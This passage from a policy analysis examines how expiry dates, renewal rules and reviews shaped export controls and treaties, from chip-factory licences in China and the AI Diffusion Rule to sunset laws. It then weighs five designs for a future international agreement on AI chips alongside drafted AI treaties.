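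This does not make the annual licence safer than VEU status. The annual licence ends each December unless officials renew it, so a delay or an unrelated dispute is enough to end it, whereas VEU status lasted until officials decided to withdraw it. The companies' experience shows only that removing the end date did not remove the main risk, which was a change of policy in Washington. A promise not to withdraw the permission before a set date would have addressed that risk more directly, but the VEU rule did not contain one.

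### The AI Diffusion Rule's country allocations

In January 2025, seven months before it called VEU status for factories a loophole, BIS proposed using the same status for data centres around the world. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains. Eighteen close US partners, including South Korea and Taiwan, were exempt from licensing. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of refusal. Most other countries were in the middle group, where approved data centres could import chips under a general authorisation, but other large purchases counted towards a limit on total computing power.

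For each country in the middle group, the basic allocation was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 22,000 of the newer B200s. The limit was on computing power, so a country could not have bought more of it by choosing better chips.

An allocation like this lets a country import chips up to a limit and restricts imports beyond it, so its expiry could help or hurt the buyer. Importing states would have gained if the licence requirement had ended with the allocation, but the requirement had no end date. A developer planning a data centre for 2028 therefore knew it would still need permission, but not how much computing power its country would be allowed.

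Seventeen EU members were in the middle group. When the Biden administration announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restricted access for some member states. They argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and said they looked forward to discussing the matter with the next administration. They objected to the limits themselves and did not ask for an expiry date or a formal review. Trump's inauguration was a week away, so they had good reason to expect that a new government might change the rule sooner than any review would.

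BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule's allocations therefore never restricted a sale, and there is no way to know whether governments would have bargained over what followed them in 2027.

Their removal gave buyers in the middle group, which included Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, more freedom but no assurance about how long it would last. Eighteen months later, BIS imposed the November 2026 licence requirement on those five countries, this time with no allocation and no end date.

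South Korea's government has been clearer about duration than the European commissioners were. It sought predictable terms for its companies and welcomed an indefinite permission in place of a one-year permission. But it was asking for a longer permission, not for a restriction to expire. An importing state can want both, since a long permission protects the factories it already has and a short restriction may let it build more later.

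## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The foreign-owned chip factories in China are one of a dozen arrangements whose dates have come round at least once.

| Case | What the date applied to | If nobody acted | Who had to agree to a renewal or change | Interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT's first term | The treaty | Disputed: it might end or continue | A majority of all parties | 25 years | Members made it permanent |
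| NPT reviews since 1995 | A review | Treaty continues | Every member | Five years | Agreement at two of six |
| Wassenaar lists | A review | Old list stays | Every member | One year | Changes nearly every year |
| Wassenaar encryption limit | A control | Limit ends for software | Every member | Two years | Members dropped it just before the date |
| US Export Administration Act | Legal authority | Authority ends, but an emergency law replaces it | Both houses and the president | Two weeks to four years | Six lapses; controls continued |
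| EU technology bans on Russia | A control | Bans end | Every member state | Usually six months; one year since 2026 | Always renewed |
| UN panel on North Korea | A monitoring mandate | Monitoring ends; bans continue | Nine of 15 Council members, with no veto | One year | Russia vetoed renewal |
| UN arms and missile restrictions on Iran | A control | Restrictions end | Nine of 15 Council members, with no veto | Five and eight years | Ended on schedule |
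| UN snapback rule for Iran | A power to restore sanctions | Power ends | Nine of 15 Council members, with no veto | Ten years | E3 used it first; the result is disputed |
| US computer thresholds | The earliest date for a change | Threshold stays | The president, after reporting to Congress | 180 days, later 60 | Five increases in 30 months |
| US–China truce | Suspensions of controls | Controls return | Each government, for its own controls | One year, then two months | Extended to January 2027 |
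| Foreign chip factories in China | A permission | Permission ends | The US government | One year | Made indefinite in 2023; annual again since 2026 |

Most controls stayed in force past their expiry dates. An expiry date helped ease trade restrictions in only two cases: mass-market encryption in 2000, and arms and missile technology for Iran in 2020 and 2023. The EU and Britain still kept their own missile restrictions on Iran. The AI chip bills in Congress and the EU's new freeze on Russian central bank assets have not yet reached their first expiry or review dates.

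### Four explanations

If potential losses determine bargaining power, the side that would lose more from a lapse should concede more to secure renewal. The US–China truce roughly fits, since Washington probably has more to lose and seems to have gained less. The EU's renewal of January 2025 fits worst. A lapse would have released €210 billion of frozen assets, yet Hungary settled for a noncommittal statement on gas. The explanation could account for this by including the votes and money that Hungary might have lost later, but it would then predict very little, because nobody can measure such losses in advance.

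One party's power to block renewal ended the North Korea panel, but the EU extended its technology bans 22 times, by six months each time, even though any member could have stopped each extension. If each of the 27 governments had had an independent 1% chance of blocking each extension, the chance of 22 renewals in a row would have been 0.99⁵⁹⁴, or about 0.3%. With a 0.1% chance of blocking, it would still have been only 55%. Governments evidently did not treat each renewal as a separate choice. The blocking rule is a better guide to who can ask for a concession than to whether a control survives.

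A fallback makes a lapse less damaging and therefore more likely. This best explains why the Export Administration Act lapsed. The North Korea panel fits the pattern least well, because its supporters refused Russia's terms even though no replacement existed when Russia cast its veto. They may have expected to manage without the panel, since the bans themselves had no end date and a substitute soon followed.

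Short terms should also discourage long investments. The chip factories in China fit this prediction least well. Samsung and SK Hynix halted new investment there under one-year waivers in 2023 but raised it under annual licences in 2026, when memory chips were scarce. By contrast, even a six-month interval was too long for the American computer thresholds.

The fallback explains more than the other three factors, and more still when combined with the blocking rule. Controls and mandates expired on schedule when someone who could block renewal preferred a lapse and everyone else could manage without them. This happened with the Export Administration Act, the North Korea panel, the encryption limit and the early restrictions on Iran. Hungary's partners could not easily manage without the sanctions on Russia, and Hungary gave way. The E3 did not want to lose snapback, so they used it before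 it expired.

A rule fitted to a dozen cases after their outcomes are known will naturally look accurate. Famous deadlines are also unusual, because few people write about uneventful renewals.

### Limited terms in treaties generally

Barbara Koremenos, whose model of trial periods fits the NPT's first term, has also studied 234 agreements picked at random from the United Nations' treaty series. The sample covers the years 1925 to 2004 and includes agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos reports that states gave most of these agreements a limited term. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos puts the share at just over half for environmental agreements and over 80% for economic ones.

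To find out when states choose a limited term, Koremenos used two separate groups of coders. One group researched each agreement's background and judged what problems the states faced. The other recorded hundreds of features of each agreement's text, including how long the agreement would last. The first group found high uncertainty in 60% of the agreements, meaning that outside events could substantially change who gained, or that nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that limited terms were more likely where uncertainty was high and the parties disliked risk, and less likely where such terms were costly.

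Economic treaties may have end dates so often because states make them under high uncertainty. In a 2009 working paper using an early version of the data, with 145 agreements, Koremenos reports high uncertainty in 80% of economic agreements and 68% of security agreements, but in fewer than half of those on the environment and human rights. A multilateral chip control would be both an economic and a security agreement, in a field that changes unusually fast, so on this evidence states would probably give it a limited term.

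The coders had to infer how uncertain the negotiators were, which is much harder than reading an end date. They recorded what each treaty provides for, not what its members did when the date arrived. The sample does not include national export controls or informal arrangements such as Wassenaar.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, one of Koremenos's examples, closely resembles a chip allocation. It gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides sign. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one. Like those African producers, a country whose data-centre industry is growing quickly would gain from a chip quota that comes up for renegotiation,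 whereas a country that already has a large industry might prefer a permanent one.

Koremenos sees a drawback to limited terms in American food-aid agreements, which Washington renegotiated every few years. The United States could pursue its foreign policy in the receiving country by promising another agreement or threatening to end the relationship.

Limited terms may also shorten the initial negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares a random sample of agreements and finds that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate, probably because states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. But states may also prefer short terms for easier subjects, which they would settle quickly anyway. Limited terms also have to be renegotiated later. If a permanent agreement takes four years to negotiate, a temporary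 one takes two and each renewal takes one, two renewals use up the time saved.

### How often domestic sunset laws end anything

American states have run the largest trial of expiry dates. In 1976 Colorado passed the first state law under which agencies would close on set dates unless legislators renewed them, and 35 states had such laws by 1982. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982) reports a survey of the officials in charge of the reviews, conducted for Common Cause, a campaign group. All 35 states replied. They had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976, and had closed almost one in five, changed one in three, and renewed most of the rest with little or no change.

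The closures were less impressive than they sound. Of the 16 agencies Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980, only one was functioning. Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws since 1976, and many of the officials were judging their own work. The longer record in Texas is more modest. According to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has conducted 603 reviews since 1977. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7%) and merged or transferred the functions of another 54 (9%).

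Reviews were cheap at first. Stephens reports an average cost of nearly $12,000 per review across the seventeen states that could estimate it, leaving out one very high and one very low figure. The median review took 500 staff hours. In Texas, the Sunset Commission spent $37.2 million between 1982 and 2013 and estimated the benefit to the state at $945.6 million, or about $25 for every dollar spent. It now estimates $17 per dollar for the period since 1985. Both estimates come from the commission itself, which has an obvious interest in showing a high return.

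The effort put into reviews varied widely. Tennessee allotted 6,000 hours to reviewing its mental health department and fewer than 50 to reviewing a group of four farming boards. In 1977, Alabama's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. An expiry date can force a vote, but an informed vote also requires funding for the review work.

Reviews also attracted a narrow audience. In 70% of states, the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of states heard only from the licensed professions the agencies regulated. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the evaluators' advice. In a review of chip controls, chipmakers and cloud companies would presumably apply that pressure, and foreign buyers would find it harder to be heard.

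Legislators can usually rescue something they want to keep. According to the Texas Comptroller, the Texas legislature held a short special session in 2009 to save the state's transport department after the bill to renew it failed. Congress can keep a programme running without renewing it, because it normally authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another, and it often provides the money after the authorisation has expired. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorisations that expired before the start of 2026. Congress had still provided $494 billion for activities under 512 of them. In its report for 2024, CBO estimated that 49% of the authorisations it listed had expired at least ten years earlier. The Export Administration Act was therefore less unusual than it looks.

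According to Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics*, the law professor Emily Berman argued in 2013 that sunset clauses in counterterrorism laws entrench strong security measures instead of limiting them. One plausible reason is that each renewal gives the measure fresh political approval. Baugus and Bose see expiry dates as a way for legislatures to bargain with the executive over who controls state boards. That bargaining is closer to how Hungary used the EU's deadlines than to a neutral review.

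The boldest claim for sunset laws is that they raise economic growth. Jones and Quandt (2025) compared American states from 1963 to 2022, before and after they adopted sunset laws and against states without them. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary by Quandt, reports that output per person rose by about 27% within ten years of adoption. That extra 2.4% a year would roughly double a typical state's growth, which seems far too large an effect for reviews that mostly covered small agencies. The estimate shrinks when the comparison leaves out poorly matched states, and some groups of states show negative effects. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, whose *New Research* promotes the findings.

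The study's finding that gains tapered off about five years after adoption is easier to believe. Quandt suggests that the first reviews eliminated the weakest agencies and the survivors then learned how to pass. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compares all 50 states, finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of state regulation, though this doesn't show that the states removed the right rules.

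### Five designs and one objector

Suppose 12 governments, some suppliers and some importers, reach an agreement on AI chips in 2027. Exports of chips above 5,000 TPP need a licence, but each importing member may buy a fixed quota without one. The first decision on the agreement's future is due in 2030. By then one importing member has a half-built data centre and a loan that runs to 2035. Eleven members want to continue the agreement and one objects. Each supplier still has its own export law.

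If the agreement expires unless every member renews it, a single objector can end it, so the importing state can count on its quota only until 2030. A lapse would also end the common licence rule, but suppliers could reimpose licences under their own laws the next day, so the importer would probably lose its quota and gain nothing. A supplier that objected could therefore ask for a great deal, especially from members that have already built. An importing state that objected to get a larger quota would have much less leverage, because it would be threatening to give up the quota it has.

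With renewal by majority, the other 11 members can outvote the objector. The importing state can count on its quota for as long as seven members support the agreement. Members whose votes are in doubt gain leverage, and six of them acting together could end the agreement. The importer is still at risk if the objector is the United States, which could lose the vote, leave the agreement and refuse the licences, because American companies design most of the chips.

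If the agreement is reviewed periodically but doesn't expire, it continues whatever the objector does. This gives the importer the firmest guarantee of its existing quota, but also leaves it with the numbers set in 2027. If chips keep improving as fast as they did between Nvidia's A100 and B200, a threshold set near the top of the range in 2027 would cover fairly ordinary chips by the early 2030s. If changes need consensus, any member that prefers the old numbers can demand concessions in return for agreeing to update them.

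Snapback would work differently, because the agreement would suspend the suppliers' stricter national controls on importing members. Any member could allege a breach, and the controls would return after 30 days unless all 12 voted to keep them suspended. A single member could therefore restore the controls without waiting for 2030. The importer could count on only those 30 days, plus any protection the agreement gives to existing contracts. Snapback gives a single supplier more leverage than any other design, although the supplier loses that leverage once it carries out its threat to restore the controls. Requiring several members to trigger the return would reduce any one supplier's leverage.

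The last design changes the default for the threshold itself. Suppose that it rises by 50% a year unless a majority votes to hold it:

| Year | Threshold (TPP) | Nvidia chips newly free of the licence rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5,000 | |
| 2028 | 7,500 | |
| 2029 | 11,250 | |
| 2030 | 16,875 | H200 (about 15,800) |
| 2031 | 25,313 | |
| 2032 | 37,969 | B200 (about 36,000) |

Blocking the 2030 increase takes seven members, so those who want to keep the restriction have to build a coalition. The importer can plan around a published schedule. Members in the middle gain leverage, as they do under majority renewal, but a lost vote delays the next step rather than ending the agreement.

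No case in the table worked quite like this. The staged end dates for the UN restrictions on Iran came closest, and they took effect even while Iran was breaking the nuclear limits. A schedule can also be wrong. American computer thresholds rose 95-fold in 30 months, while an increase of 50% a year would have raised them less than threefold. For AI, a schedule could instead loosen controls dangerously quickly, because better software gets more out of the same chip. A chip that negotiators in 2027 judge safe to release in 2032 may by then be able to do much more than they expected.

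### Proposed agreements on AI

Several researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit AI development by restricting the training of AI systems as well as trade in chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to discuss changing its two computing thresholds. It also includes a promise to negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race, copied from the weakest part of the NPT.

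The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of AI much smarter than people until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement with no end date and a review conference every three years. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require members to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Members would also control exports of AI chips and the means of making them.

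The agreement would be reviewed but would not expire, and very few members would control changes to it. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would amend the agreement by consensus. A technical body could change details such as thresholds, subject to the council's veto. Scher and colleagues want the limits to be hard to loosen, because they expect pressure to relax them and because models trained with a given amount of computing keep getting more capable. Other members could attend the review conferences and recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

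An importing state could keep using existing AI under this draft, but it could not vote to raise the limits or wait for them to expire. It could leave on 12 months' notice, under the same "supreme interests" condition as in the NPT. But it would first have to surrender or disable all its larger chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Threatening to leave would therefore give it almost no leverage.

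In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and concentrates on how such limits should end. He looked at the duration and withdrawal clauses of major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty because its purpose had been achieved. The closest precedent for a numerical limit on technology is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships and their guns. After about 14 years, any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, which Japan did.

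Finke sees two dangers in a fixed end date. AI companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand, and the date would give everyone with a stake in renewal an occasion to lobby governments. He still recommends a five-year term, because nobody can yet specify what would make further development safe. A new organisation would use those years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw at four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the shortest time yet taken to build a leading AI data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

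The agreement is most vulnerable in the fifth year. If both the conditions and the extension needed every party's consent, a government that wanted to resume unrestricted development could refuse both and let the agreement expire. Finke's partial remedy for deadlock over the conditions is to name in advance a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough. Importing states would then want to know whether they were in that group.
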